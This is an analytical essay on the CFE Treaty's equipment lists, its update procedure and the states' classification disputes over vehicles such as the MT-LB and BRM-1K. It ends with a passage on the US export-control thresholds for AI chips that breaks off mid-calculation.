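Classification mattered more for trainers, because an aircraft that failed to qualify as a primary trainer could count as a combat aircraft. The lists of exempt equipment lack the sentence that extends an entry to all models and versions of the equipment, so an air force that developed a more heavily armed version of a listed trainer could not rely on the old entry to cover it.

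The gap in Article II also affected the duty to report new equipment. The Protocol requires states to report any new type that meets a definition "or which falls under a category" on its lists. According to the US commentary, the quoted phrase is meant for trainers and transport helicopters, which would otherwise have had no definition to meet.

Another protocol contains a list with no definition at all. It names seven two-seat training versions of Soviet-designed combat aircraft:

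- SU-15U and SU-17U;
- MiG-15U, MiG-21U, MiG-23U and MiG-25U;
- UIL-28.

Most of these would have counted as combat aircraft under the type rule because they were versions of listed types such as the MiG-21. The protocol let each state remove up to 550 of them from the count, including no more than 130 MiG-25Us, if it certified within 40 months of the treaty's entry into force that they were unarmed. Technicians first had to remove any weapon mounts, aiming equipment or electronic warfare systems, or make them permanently unusable.

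The treaty does not define a "combat-capable trainer". The negotiators worked from a general understanding that two-seat versions of single-seat aircraft could qualify, and then bargained over which models to name. NATO's members proposed none of their own aircraft. Their two-seat F-16s, for instance, were fully capable of combat, and the members thought these planes too valuable to disarm.

The resulting list was "final and not subject to revision". No later aircraft could be added, however closely it resembled the seven on the list, so nobody ever had to decide what those seven had in common. If the list had been open, a state could have argued for adding a modern two-seat fighter because it was also used for training, and the other states would have had no agreed test for refusing.

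### What each form costs

Legal theorists have long studied a similar choice in domestic law. A legislature can set a speed limit of 50 miles an hour, or it can require drivers to go at a reasonable speed and let the courts decide what is reasonable. Theorists call the first a rule and the second a standard. Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner analysed the trade-off in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* in 1974. A precise rule takes more work to write but less to apply, and it always catches some harmless conduct (over-inclusion) and misses some harmful conduct (under-inclusion).

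*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards, when someone judges what they did. Kaplow argues that a law's level of detail is a separate question. Writing a rule is therefore most worthwhile when the same situation recurs often, because the authorities do the work once and everyone reuses it.

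The CFE Treaty used both standards and rules. "High cross-country mobility" is a standard, so someone has to judge whether a vehicle meets it after the vehicle exists. The threshold of 16.5 tonnes is a rule. The named list is also a rule, and it goes further because the signatories had classified each type before inspections began. The list is long, but each entry is easy to apply. Europe had thousands of T-72s and inspections every year, so it was clearly worth classifying the T-72 once in advance.

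The errors are the kinds the theory predicts. The battery-carrying BTR-60 counts as a troop carrier but carries no troops, which is over-inclusion. The 16.4-tonne tank is a case of under-inclusion, at least for the tank ceiling. A list alone would have been far more under-inclusive, because it would have missed every new type until the parties updated it.

The analogy with domestic law fails because a court can decide what speed was reasonable even if the driver objects. In the Joint Consultative Group, the state whose vehicle was in question could block any decision about it. A standard that depends on later judgement may therefore never acquire a definite meaning, which made it more valuable to agree on names in advance.

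## How new types were notified and added

The signatories' agreed lists covered only the equipment of 1990. The preamble to the Protocol on Existing Types, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, describes them as "valid as of the date of Treaty signature". Armies were already testing replacements for some of this equipment. France, for instance, had prototypes of the Leclerc, which would replace its AMX-30 tank.

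The negotiators therefore wrote a procedure for updating the lists. Its main purpose, according to the US government's commentary (in the part that begins with the Federation of American Scientists' *Article XXII*), was to keep the Protocol valid as armies changed their equipment. Each government had a firm duty to report new equipment, but the governments had only a loose collective duty to add it to the lists. In 2006, more than fifteen years after signature, the first update was still unfinished.

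### The procedure step by step

Article II of the treaty requires the parties to update the lists periodically, and Section IV of the Protocol sets out how:

1. A new type, or a new model or version of a listed type, enters service with a state's armed forces inside the treaty area.
2. Its owner notifies all the other parties. The notice is due when the equipment enters service, so the owner cannot wait for the annual exchange of data in December.
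3. At the same time, the owner sends them photographs and the required technical data, such as a tank's weight and gun calibre.
4. Within 60 days of the notice, the parties "initiate update actions" through the Joint Consultative Group.
5. The Group decides by consensus whether to change the list.

The signatories applied these rules provisionally, as with the photographs of 1990, so they also had to report new equipment in the nearly two years before the treaty entered into force.

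Article XVI of the treaty defines consensus as "the absence of any objection by any representative of a State Party". A government could let a new entry pass by staying silent, but a single objection was enough to stop it. In 1990, 22 governments could block an entry. By 1996, 30 could, because the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia had broken up.

Under Article II, an update is not an amendment to the treaty, so although any party could still veto it, it did not need ratification by every party. That saved a great deal of time. The 1999 agreement to adapt the treaty did need every party's ratification, and seven years later only Belarus, Kazakhstan and Russia had completed the process, according to *Conventional arms control*, a chapter in SIPRI's yearbook. (Ukraine had ratified the agreement but not deposited the document.) If every new howitzer had needed 30 ratifications, the parties could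 hardly have kept the lists current, even with goodwill on all sides.

### Gaps in the procedure

Section IV did not require a state to tell the others about new equipment until it entered service, so a state could develop and test a tank for years without sending them a photograph. Armies would probably have refused a stricter rule, since they keep prototypes secret and cancel many of them. But this rule gave the other governments no time to discuss how to classify a vehicle before it entered service.

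Equipment outside the treaty area was exempt too. According to the US commentary, the United States would not have to report new types that it deployed elsewhere, or that crossed the area within seven days on their way to another destination. This could delay notification for years. The Stryker, an American wheeled troop carrier, began reaching units in Washington State in 2002, but the first regiment equipped with it did not move to Germany until 2006. Russia could likewise field a new vehicle in Siberia indefinitely without the other parties being entitled to any data on it.

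Section IV also did not require notice of a new type held only by internal security forces, although other parts of the treaty could oblige the owner to report its holdings.

Section IV also did not require a notice when a type left service. The annual data would show the numbers falling to zero, but that did not trigger any action on the list. A leftover entry makes the list longer and gives inspectors one more vehicle to learn, but it does little harm. It can be useful if an army brings old equipment back, as Russia did in 2022 when it took T-62 tanks out of storage for the war in Ukraine.

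The most serious gap was that the parties had 60 days to "initiate" an update but no deadline for completing one. The Protocol doesn't define "initiate", and putting the item on the Joint Consultative Group's agenda would probably have been enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on the Joint Consultative Group* (1990), another part of the treaty, provided for two regular sessions a year of up to four weeks each. If the sessions were evenly spaced, about five months passed between them, so the 60 days could begin and end without a session where the item could be raised. Any state could call an additional session, which had to open within 15 days, but a government seems very unlikely to have done that just to add a new mortar.

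The duty to initiate also fell on "the States Parties" together. The Netherlands, as depositary, had to inform the parties about ratifications, amendments, withdrawals and conferences, but the treaty did not make it or anyone else responsible for keeping the master copy of the lists. The chairmanship of the Group rotated among the parties in French alphabetical order. If 60 days passed without action, the parties had failed collectively, and no single government was responsible.

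### The Leclerc as an example

The Group's proceedings are confidential unless it decides otherwise, so most of what governments told each other about individual types is not public. But the treaty's provisions show what should have happened when the Leclerc entered service with the French army in the early 1990s.

Until then, France did not have to give notice. Its prototypes fell under the exemption for research and development, and tanks still at the factory under the exemption for manufacture.

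If the first Leclercs had entered service on 1 March, France would have had to notify the other parties that day and send them the photographs, the tank's gun calibre (120 mm) and its unladen weight (roughly three times the treaty's minimum). The parties would then have had until 30 April to start an update, with no further deadlines after that.

The missing entry did not affect the ceilings. The Leclerc plainly meets the definition of a battle tank, so France had to count it from 1 March and include it in the data it sent out the following December. Inspectors who found one in a French barracks could compare it with the photographs. The only thing missing was the other governments' agreement that the Leclerc is a battle tank, and nobody was likely to dispute that.

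Russia's T-90, which entered service at about the same time, was developed from the T-72, a type already on the list. Russia could have reported it as a new type or as a new version of the T-72, since the treaty defines neither term. Either way, Russia had the same duties and the tank had the same effect on the ceilings. But if the T-90 was a version of the T-72, the parties had nothing to add to the list, because the entry "T-72" already covered all versions. The Protocol still required them to initiate an update after every notice, including notices of new versions.

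Listing mattered far more for exemptions. A new command vehicle built on an M113 hull counted as a troop carrier until it was added to the look-alike list, so any delay hurt only its owner, and a single objection could keep the vehicle off the list permanently.

An army that bought an entirely new family of vehicles was in a better position, because the rule that every variant counts applies only to listed carriers. Until the parties listed the new carrier, only the definitions in Article II applied to its command version, so a command version built without room for an infantry squad was a look-alike from its first day in service. Once the parties listed the basic carrier, the command version would need its own entry to stay exempt. On this reading, the owner had a reason not to hurry the listing, or at least to insist that the parties list the whole family at once.

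### Three review conferences

The parties met in Vienna in 1996, 2001 and 2006 to review how the treaty was working. Each time, updating the lists came up as unfinished work.

| | 1996 | 2001 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finding** | No update since the treaty's conclusion | Mandate of 1996 not completely fulfilled | Mandate still not completely fulfilled |
| **Deadline** | None | As soon as possible | Before the next review conference |
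| **Yearly updates** | To be considered | To be considered | To be considered |
| **Electronic version** | To be considered | To be considered | Not mentioned |
| **Who agreed** | All parties | All parties | A group of parties |

In 1996 the parties instructed their delegations in the Joint Consultative Group to update the lists and correct any inaccuracies. They also asked the Group to consider yearly updates and an electronic version in all six official languages. At the same conference, they agreed to try to supply their annual data on diskette as well as on paper. With both the lists and the data in electronic form, an official could have checked every type in a neighbour's declaration against the agreed names in a few minutes.

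Five years later, the task was still incomplete. The OSCE's *Conclusions officielles de la deuxième Conférence chargée d'examiner le fonctionnement du Traité* (2001), the French version of the parties' joint conclusions, repeats the instructions of 1996 almost word for word and asks the Group to finish as soon as possible. (The OSCE is the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the regional security body based in Vienna.)

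The phrase "not completely" suggests that the Group had made some progress between 1996 and 2001. But the conclusions list no entry that it had added, corrected or removed. The Group may have adopted partial updates and kept them confidential, or it may have produced only drafts. Diplomats also use such phrases to avoid admitting that they have made no progress.

Dunay's *The CFE Process after the Second Review Conference of the Treaty*, an article in the OSCE's yearbook, gives the fullest account of the 2001 discussion. It lists eleven delegations that raised the subject: Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Norway, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia, Spain and Turkey. All but Slovakia were then members of NATO. Russia, which had inherited most of the Soviet equipment on the lists, did not raise the subject.

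Ten of the eleven mentioned the problem without pressing it, but Norway's representative, Jan Arve Knutsen, warned that uncertainty about which weapons the treaty covered would "hamper the work of our inspectors for years to come" and cause needless friction.

The 2006 conference could not agree on a final document. A group of parties issued its own account, which NATO published as the *Statement at the Closing Session of the 2006 CFE Review Conference* (2006). These parties called on the Joint Consultative Group to complete the update before the next review conference, due in 2011, but no longer asked for an electronic version.

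That deadline came too late. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007, although its diplomats kept attending the Joint Consultative Group for several more years. They stopped in March 2015, as Felgenhauer (2015) reported in *A Treaty That Ended the Cold War in Europe Is Denounced in Moscow*. Under the treaty's definition of consensus, an absent state cannot object, so the remaining parties may have found it easier to agree on a list after that. But a list was less useful to them, because Russia was no longer reporting its equipment or admitting inspectors.

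### Lists that armies kept for themselves

An army still needed to know which of its vehicles to report, even if diplomats had not updated the Protocol. American forces in Europe had their own list, a table in United States Army Europe's regulation *Arms-Control Compliance* (2016) of equipment present in Europe that was subject to the treaty. The army updated the table in that edition, which replaced the 2011 edition.

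The regulation also required the headquarters staff who managed modernisation to tell the arms control staff about new equipment. A unit needed a control number before moving almost any item subject to the treaty, except for trips to local training areas and short helicopter missions. The arms control staff compiled monthly reports of what each unit held.

The army presumably managed to revise its table because it did not have to ask 29 other governments. But the table recorded only the American view of what counted. That was enough for ordinary reporting, because each state was responsible for its own data. It did not help when another state classified the same vehicle differently.

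### The 1999 agreement left the procedure alone

The parties had a good opportunity to repair the procedure when they renegotiated the treaty between 1997 and 1999. They rewrote the ceilings, the counting rules' references to them, and the rules on exchanging data. But the *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999), as published in the Dutch government's Officiële bekendmakingen, left the paragraph on updating the lists unchanged. It also kept the Joint Consultative Group's duty to make the updates, but moved it from item D to item F in a longer list of tasks.

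The agreement would have created more work of this kind by allowing other European states to join the treaty. An applicant would have had to declare its existing types of equipment when it applied, and the Group would then have had to settle the terms of entry by consensus.

The same agreement's procedure for raising ceilings might have suited the lists better. A state that wanted to raise its ceiling by more than a set amount needed the consent of all the others. It had to give at least 90 days' notice, and the increase took effect on the date it named unless another state objected within the first 60 days.

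If that rule had applied to equipment, France could have proposed adding the Leclerc, and the list would have been updated without a meeting unless a government objected within 60 days. Each state would have kept its veto but would have had to use it openly and before the deadline. Under the existing procedure, a government could delay an entry simply by leaving the matter for the next session.

Automatic acceptance also has risks, because an overworked ministry might have missed a notification that exempted several hundred of a neighbour's vehicles. According to the 2001 conclusions, the parties were exchanging nearly 6,000 notifications a year, apart from the annual data. The negotiators could have limited the rule to additions that count toward the ceilings and kept full consensus for exemptions. The agreement shows no sign that they considered either version of the rule.

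### Why the update stalled

The need for consensus can't be the whole explanation, because the parties reached several harder decisions by consensus in the same years. In 1996 they agreed to change the limits on Russian forces on Europe's northern and southern flanks, which affected governments' security interests. In 1999 all 30 signed an agreement that replaced the treaty's basic structure. They could presumably have agreed to add the Leclerc if they had wanted to spend time on it.

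The other states had little reason to add a new tank to the list, because it counted whether or not it was listed. Most parties were also far below their ceilings. The 2006 statement gives total holdings of under 25,000 tanks against a limit of 40,000, and under 45,000 armoured combat vehicles against 60,000. With that much room, a government could tolerate some doubt about how to classify a few dozen vehicles.

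The Joint Consultative Group was also busy with 15 other issues that the 1996 conference had given it to resolve, from rules on photography to the financing of inspections. From early 1997 it was negotiating the adapted treaty as well. Working in six languages added to the burden. The French version of the 2001 conclusions includes corrections made two weeks after the conference to match the translation to the English, and a revised list would have had hundreds of entries to check in the same way.

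Dunay's reading fits this explanation. He calls updating the lists a "minor technical matter" and argues that the parties included it in their 2001 conclusions because it was easy to agree on. He also reports that nearly 94 per cent of inspections had left no doubt about compliance. Norway's warning does not seem to have come true on a large scale. According to the 2006 statement, the equipment inspectors counted at declared sites matched the owners' data almost without exception.

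The ten years it took suggests that the task was not both minor and uncontroversial. In 2001 the delegations agreed that the lists should be updated, but not on what the new lists should contain. The 1996 instructions covered removals as well as additions. Adding a Leclerc changes no state's total, but removing an entry or moving a vehicle to the look-alike list can change a state's total immediately, and the states on both sides of the question each had a veto.

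By 2006 some governments were openly unhappy about this. In their statement, they listed "unilateral reinterpretation" of how to categorise and report items in the Protocol among the treaty's continuing problems, and said that some of those problems had political as well as technical significance. If delegations treated the update as a single package, a dispute over a few entries could have delayed all the uncontroversial ones. This is hard to confirm because the Group's proceedings are confidential, but it would explain why even the easy additions took so long.

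How a vehicle was classified could also matter more than the overall totals suggest, because the treaty had regional limits too. Dunay reports that in May 2001 Russia declared 1,304 tanks and 2,246 armoured combat vehicles in its flank area. This was 4 tanks and 106 armoured combat vehicles over the limits of 1,300 and 2,140, which the parties had agreed on in 1999 and were already using as a yardstick. Treating 106 troop carriers as look-alikes would have brought Russia within the armoured combat vehicle limit without moving any vehicles.

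Low priority probably explains most of the delay. Dunay's description fits most of the entries, but not the few that determined whether a large group of vehicles counted, which were the ones a state had most reason to veto.

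## How states disputed particular models

Nearly all the disputes on the public record concern lightly armoured vehicles of Soviet design, and many concern the MT-LB family. Nobody disputed that a T-72 was a battle tank. The disputes raised four questions.

| Question | Main example | Could an inspection answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the type belong on the lists at all? | MT-LB-U | No |
| Which category does it fall in? | BRM-1K | No |
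| Is it a version of a listed type? | Kondor | Partly |
| Does an exempt vehicle really have the feature that exempts it? | MT-LBT, ambulances | Usually |

Inspectors could look for seats in a vehicle or measure its gun, but this did not help much with the first two questions, which were mostly about what the governments had agreed to.

Because the Joint Consultative Group met in confidence, most of the public evidence comes from the United States. The US Senate approved a 1996 change to the treaty on condition that the president report every year on the other parties' compliance. The US State Department's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011) explains that, for each state the president could not certify as compliant, the report had to describe the allegations, what the United States had done about them and how the state had replied. The reports are therefore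 unusually specific about models and dates, but they give Russia's replies only as American officials summarised them.

### The MT-LB bargain

The Soviet army used the MT-LB, a low, tracked vehicle with thin armour, mainly to tow anti-tank guns. MT stands for the Russian for "multi-purpose tractor". In the north, where it handled snow and ice better than other vehicles, the army also used it to carry infantry.

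The MT-LB towed anti-tank guns, which the treaty did not limit, so the Soviet delegation had a reasonable case for keeping it out of the treaty. But an ordinary MT-LB also had seats along both sides for a full infantry squad, and NATO had good reason to worry about thousands of vehicles that could quickly switch from towing guns to carrying infantry.

The Soviet Union proposed the compromise in the Protocol's footnote. An MT-LB counted as a troop carrier unless mechanics had replaced its left-hand seats with ammunition racks, welded on at six or more points. The altered vehicle, which the American reports call the MT-LBT, keeps seats only for a gun crew, which is smaller than a squad. States could carry out this conversion outside the sites where they destroyed other surplus equipment.

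American officials defended the deal by arguing that the alteration was as effective as the changes NATO armies had made to many of their own look-alikes. NATO could not easily ask for more, because it had obtained about twenty exemptions for versions of the M113 alone.

Of the 10,200 MT-LBs that Moscow reported at signature, 8,900 were already look-alikes and so did not count toward the ceilings. Many had probably been tractors for years, because both versions were in the Soviet inventory before the treaty entered into force, according to an August 2005 U.S. government compliance report. If so, the conversion procedure in the footnote could exempt at most the remaining 1,300, while the MT-LBT's place on the look-alike list exempted nearly seven times as many.

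The exemption greatly reduced what the Soviet Union had to destroy. A state had to remove every vehicle above its ceiling, so each MT-LB left off the count meant one fewer to remove. The Soviet Union declared roughly 30,000 armoured combat vehicles when it signed and could keep 20,000, which left about 10,000 to remove. If the 8,900 MT-LB tractors had counted, it would have had to remove nearly 19,000.

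### Racks and seats in Chechnya

The bargain depended on the racks staying in place. According to the U.S. government, any unit with the vehicles could easily swap seats for racks, or racks for seats, itself. The two versions look almost the same from the outside.

Two American inspections in 2002 suggested that Russian units had been doing this for the war in Chechnya. In February, Russian escorts told inspectors that about 40 vehicles might have gone to Chechnya, and the inspectors saw about 40 MT-LBT ammunition racks stacked in a shed. In October, another team examined more than 60 MT-LBTs that might have returned from Chechnya. The welds on all of their racks looked recent, and a few vehicles needed more welds to complete the conversion.

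The army most likely took out the racks, used the vehicles to carry infantry and welded the racks back in before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors did not see this happen, but fresh welds on 60 vehicles are hard to explain otherwise. In July 2003 Russia's declared holdings in its flank area were almost 80 armoured combat vehicles below the adapted treaty's limit, and 60 more troop carriers would have used up most of that margin.

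It was less clear whether Russia had broken a rule. The 40-month period for converting MT-LBs had ended in 1995, and the treaty did not specify how states could remove equipment from the count after that. Several NATO members had since converted treaty-limited equipment to other military uses without objection in the Joint Consultative Group. No government formally objected to Russia's conversions either. The United States held that a state had to show such changes in its annual data and give notice whenever a unit's holdings of troop carriers changed by 10 per cent or more. Russia's annual data regularly showed the changes, but its notices were not always on time.

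Azerbaijan had a smaller dispute of the same kind. After inspections in 1999 and 2000, the United States alleged that some Azerbaijani MT-LBTs lacked the proper modifications. Azerbaijani officials replied that their defence ministry had assured the foreign ministry that the vehicles now met the treaty's requirements. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control Agreements and Nonproliferation Agreements*, which covers 2001, calls this answer plausible but notes that no later inspection had confirmed it.

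### Ambulances on troop-carrier hulls

Inspectors had fewer criteria for identifying ambulances. The MT-LB footnote specified racks and a minimum number of welds, but Article II exempted ambulances on troop-carrier hulls without saying what equipment an ambulance must have. States also did not have to get the other states to accept their ambulances by name or supply a photograph of the interior, as they did for look-alikes. The 1996 review conference left the problem with the Joint Consultative Group.

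The exemption soon caused trouble. *CFE Compliance Report Issued; Treaty Adaptation Talks Continue*, Boese's account of the American report of June 1998, states that Russia left more than 180 armoured combat vehicles out of its July 1997 data by marking them as ambulances.

Russia's data for January 1999 suggested that the problem had gone away at two of the sites. Then an American-led inspection around Sevastopol, the Black Sea port, found more doubtful ambulances and a matching fall in the number of Russia's declared troop carriers. The United States could not tell how many of the suspect vehicles Russia had dealt with and how many it had only moved.

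American officials had two main pieces of evidence. Some of the ambulances were BTR-70s and BTR-80s, eight-wheeled troop carriers with doors so small that getting a stretcher through them is almost impossible. Ambulances had also replaced the usual troop carriers in motor rifle battalions, which are infantry units that travel in armoured vehicles. These ambulances were unchanged except for a painted red cross, and they were parked with the rest of the battalion's equipment.

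From September 2000, Russian representatives maintained that the matter was settled. When the Americans raised it again in 2001, the Russians questioned whether the examples were significant and said that their own inspectors often saw more ambulances at American and German sites. The Americans answered that their complaint was about ambulances replacing a unit's troop carriers, not about the total number. The Russian reply does not explain the doors or the missing troop carriers, so the American case looks stronger, at least as American officials reported the exchange. The 2011 report still lists the ambulances among Russia's compliance issues.

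Ukraine got a different result with similar vehicles. In the autumn of 2000 it redesignated about 150 armoured combat vehicles as ambulances. The vehicles had come back to the army from the internal security forces, and some were of types poorly suited to the job. A Ukrainian representative said openly that the redesignation was a way of dealing with vehicles that would otherwise have been surplus.

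This seemed a clearer admission than anything Russia had said. But in May 2001 Ukraine assured the United States that none of its units had ambulances in place of their troop carriers, and in August it began notifying the other parties of how many ambulances certain units held. The United States then dropped the complaint. It seems to have cared more about whether an infantry battalion could still ride to battle in a vehicle than about whether the vehicle made a good ambulance.

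Ukraine gave its notices voluntarily. The adapted treaty of 1999, which never took effect, would have required every party to give such notices. That would have partly answered the question left open in 1996.

### Vehicles missing from the data

Look-alikes did not count toward the ceilings, but states had to report them. Russia refused to report two kinds of vehicle. One was the MT-LB-U, a longer relative of the MT-LB used as a command post, among other things. The other was the IRM, an engineer reconnaissance vehicle that the United States regarded as a look-alike of an infantry fighting vehicle.

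The MT-LB-U and the IRM had both appeared in the Soviet Union's data at signature and in Russia's first data exchange, in July 1992. Russia later insisted that including them had been a technical error. That is hard to accept for the MT-LB-U, because the Protocol lists it by name, as the U.S. State Department pointed out in its report covering 2001. The department did not say the same of the IRM, so Russia may have had a better argument there.

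If Russia thought the MT-LB-U did not belong on the list, it could have asked the other parties to remove it. Instead, it stopped reporting the vehicle without getting their consent. In some cases it also left the two vehicles out of its briefings to inspectors.

Doing this gave Russia no extra room under the ceilings, but it made checking harder for the other states, because inspectors are less likely to examine a vehicle they do not know is there.

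Armenia also left vehicles out of its data. It had stopped declaring MT-LB-Us for several years, but after inspectors found a few in 2000, its next annual data included exactly the number they had seen. This did not reassure the Americans, because Armenia had once declared far more of these vehicles and its forces had not changed much since.

The same thing happened with tanks. In May 1999 an American inspector saw several T-55s at a Russian repair workshop in Georgia, and the Russian escorts said that three of them belonged to Armenia, which had never declared any. Armenia's data for January 2001 included three tanks labelled "T-54/T-55". An army can be expected to know which of the two types it owns, even if inspectors might confuse them, as at Buy in 1992. Armenia did not list the types separately until its data for January 2004.

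A third Armenian case concerned who owned the vehicles. An American-led inspection in May 2000 found a few MT-LBs and MT-LBTs that Armenia had not declared. Armenian officials said the MT-LBs belonged to a society that prepares young people for military service. This did not resolve the discrepancy, because Armenia had not declared any MT-LBs in its internal security forces either.

### The complaint of "unilateral reinterpretation"

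In a statement published after the 2006 review conference, NATO accused a state of "unilateral reinterpretation" of the Protocol without naming the state or the models in dispute. An annex of 13 unresolved issues for the Joint Consultative Group included the "notification of certain types of armament and equipment", but did not specify the types.

In its 2011 report, the U.S. State Department made a more specific allegation that matches the complaint. It said Russia had improperly reported some armoured infantry fighting vehicles as look-alikes and had then stopped reporting them at all. Reporting them as look-alikes took the vehicles off the count, and no longer reporting them also took them out of the data.

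The vehicle was probably the BRM-1K, a reconnaissance vehicle that the Protocol lists as the BRM-1. The U.S. Mission to the OSCE's *CFE/CSBM* (2008), a cable to Washington about that year's exchange of military data, reports that Russia omitted the BRM-1K, while every other country that owned it declared it as an armoured infantry fighting vehicle. Russia had also omitted it the year before.

The cable does not prove the connection, because it dates from two and a half years after the conference and does not concern CFE data. Russia had by then stopped supplying data under the CFE Treaty, so the cable deals with the Vienna Document, a separate and less detailed exchange among all the OSCE states. Still, no other model in the American reports fits the description as well.

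If the vehicle was the BRM-1K, Russia had a respectable argument for part of what it did, since the BRM-1K does not meet the definition of an infantry fighting vehicle and counted only because it was on the list. But its 73 mm gun also disqualifies it as a look-alike. Leaving it out was more consistent with the definitions than calling it a look-alike, but meant disregarding a list entry that Russia had no right to remove on its own.

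### New versions with bigger guns

By September 2001 Russia had sent small numbers of two new vehicles, the Kondor and the Berkut, to Chechnya. Both were variants of the MT-LB and looked much like it. The Russian press reported that they had stronger armour and a better engine. According to other reports, each had a crew of two and room for at least eight soldiers. The Berkut had a heavy machine gun, and the Kondor had a 30 mm cannon.

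The cannon made the Kondor hard to classify. Under the type rule, it was an armoured personnel carrier because it was a version of the MT-LB. But Article II defines a squad carrier with a cannon of that size as an infantry fighting vehicle, a category with its own, lower limit.

In its report on 2001, the U.S. State Department compared the two vehicles with the definitions instead of using the type rule, and concluded that the Berkut would be an armoured personnel carrier and the Kondor an armoured infantry fighting vehicle. It did not accuse Russia of a violation. Russia could say that the vehicles were still being tested, and Article III exempts equipment used only for research and development. That argument would have weakened with time, because 10 or 12 of the vehicles were by then undergoing "military tests" in a war.

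In October 2002, American inspectors visited a storage site where Russia said it had more than 90 MT-LB variants, all exclusively for research and development. That is a large number for this purpose. The inspectors saw more than 70 of them, under canvas covers. The escorts said the rest were in a storage building, which they declared a "sensitive point" and refused to open.

The dispute ended in December 2003, when Russia notified the other states that both vehicles had entered service and included them in its data for a naval infantry unit. It declared the Berkut as an armoured personnel carrier and the Kondor as an armoured infantry fighting vehicle, as the Americans had classified them. In this case, the two governments categorised a new version by the definition, even though the type rule would have put it in a different category.

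The BTR-80A could have caused the same argument. It entered Russian service in the 1990s and is a version of the BTR-80, a listed troop carrier, with a 30 mm cannon instead of a heavy machine gun. The type rule makes it an armoured personnel carrier, although it appears to fit Article II's definition of an infantry fighting vehicle. The American reports covering 2001, 2002 to 2003, and 2010 do not mention it. The states that owned it may have agreed on how to declare it, or any disagreement may have stayed within the Joint Consultative Group.

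States could also dispute new equipment whose category nobody doubted. Armenia bought WM-80 rocket launchers from China and notified the other states late, without following the treaty's procedures for photographs and technical data. It did invite other governments to a demonstration in August 2000. The remaining dispute was over how many launchers Armenia had received. Press reports suggested it was more than Armenia had declared, which Armenia denied.

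### What a state could do about a dispute

A government that doubted another state's data could send inspectors, ask that state directly or take the question to the Joint Consultative Group. The treaty had no court, arbitrator or panel of experts to decide, for example, whether a vehicle was an ambulance.

Inspections often uncovered facts, such as the stacked racks, the narrow doors and Armenia's undeclared vehicles. But inspectors could only record what they saw, and escorts could keep them from seeing some equipment, as they did with the MT-LB variants in the storage building.

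Under Article XVI of the treaty, any party could put any treaty issue on the agenda of the Joint Consultative Group. The Group was supposed to try to resolve differences of interpretation, but it could not rule against a state that disagreed. The United States and its allies raised their complaints there repeatedly, and also at the 2001 and 2006 review conferences, in NATO's meetings with Russia and in bilateral talks. The U.S. State Department wrote that Russian officials generally tried to deflect the complaints and often answered with unsubstantiated accusations against NATO members.

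Disputes ended when the state that owned the vehicles changed its data or gave an explanation that the other side accepted, as Russia did for the Kondor and Ukraine did for its ambulances. When the owner refused to do either, as with Russia's MT-LB-Us, the complaint went into the next year's report.

NATO members also applied pressure outside the Group by saying that they would consider ratifying the adapted treaty only if all parties kept to the agreed limits. Russia wanted that treaty, so it had a reason to reduce its numbers in the flank area. It also had a reason to reduce them only on paper, because marking vehicles as ambulances with a red cross was easier than moving a battalion.

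A party could respond to a serious violation by withdrawing from the treaty, but no party was going to withdraw over a few hundred troop carriers. American officials did not consider any of these disputes militarily significant for the United States or for NATO as a whole. They pursued the disputes anyway, reasoning that governments that get away with small violations may conclude they can disregard the rules whenever they like.

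Russia's suspension of the treaty in December 2007 removed most of these remaining remedies. By the end of November 2010, Russia had rejected 90 inspection requests from the United States and its allies. The allies protested the refusals in the Joint Consultative Group and stopped pursuing the older arguments about ambulances and look-alikes.

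## Regulating AI chips by performance formula

The main American rule on AI chips covers any chip whose calculated performance passes a threshold, and it names no products. It works like Article II of the CFE Treaty without a Protocol on Existing Types. The rule is entry 3A090 on the Commerce Control List, which covers goods that may need a licence to leave the United States. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the rule.

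The Bureau introduced the entry in October 2022. Nvidia, the American company that sells most of the world's AI chips, soon offered products that fell just outside it. The Bureau rewrote the thresholds a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip to fall just below the new ones.

### What the entry covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, a correction published in February 2025, reprints the whole entry, which relies on two measures.

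Total processing performance, or TPP, measures how much arithmetic a chip can do. AI models consist mostly of one operation, which is to multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The formula counts how many of these a chip can perform at its theoretical peak:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (bit length)

The formula includes the 2 because chip makers count the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

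Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. It measures computing power per square millimetre.

Together, the two measures sort data-centre chips into those under strict control (.a), those under less strict control (.b) and those the entry does not cover.

| TPP | Density under 1.6 | 1.6 to under 3.2 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
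|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | Not covered | Not covered | .b | .a |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | Not covered | .b | .b | .a |
| 4,800 or more | .a | .a | .a | .a |

A 2023 exception created by the Bureau lets exporters ship .b chips without a licence, but they must notify the Bureau before sending them to China or another country under a US arms embargo. A third group, .c, covers fast memory chips.

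The thresholds appear unchanged as of December 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) amended the entry in April, but only to postpone a deadline for chip designers. A larger change took effect on 19 November, when the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) dropped a worldwide licence requirement that the government had never enforced. It also added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the countries, including China, for which exporters need a licence. None of the main changes listed in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) concerns the chip thresholds.

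### Scoring an H100

The H100, released in 2022, was Nvidia's leading AI training chip for about two years. Its brochure gives a speed of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips half the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. The entry counts only calculations without the shortcut, so the relevant speed is 989.4 trillion. Nvidia already counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, so the figure does not need to be doubled.

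- TPP: 989.4 × 16 = about 15,830
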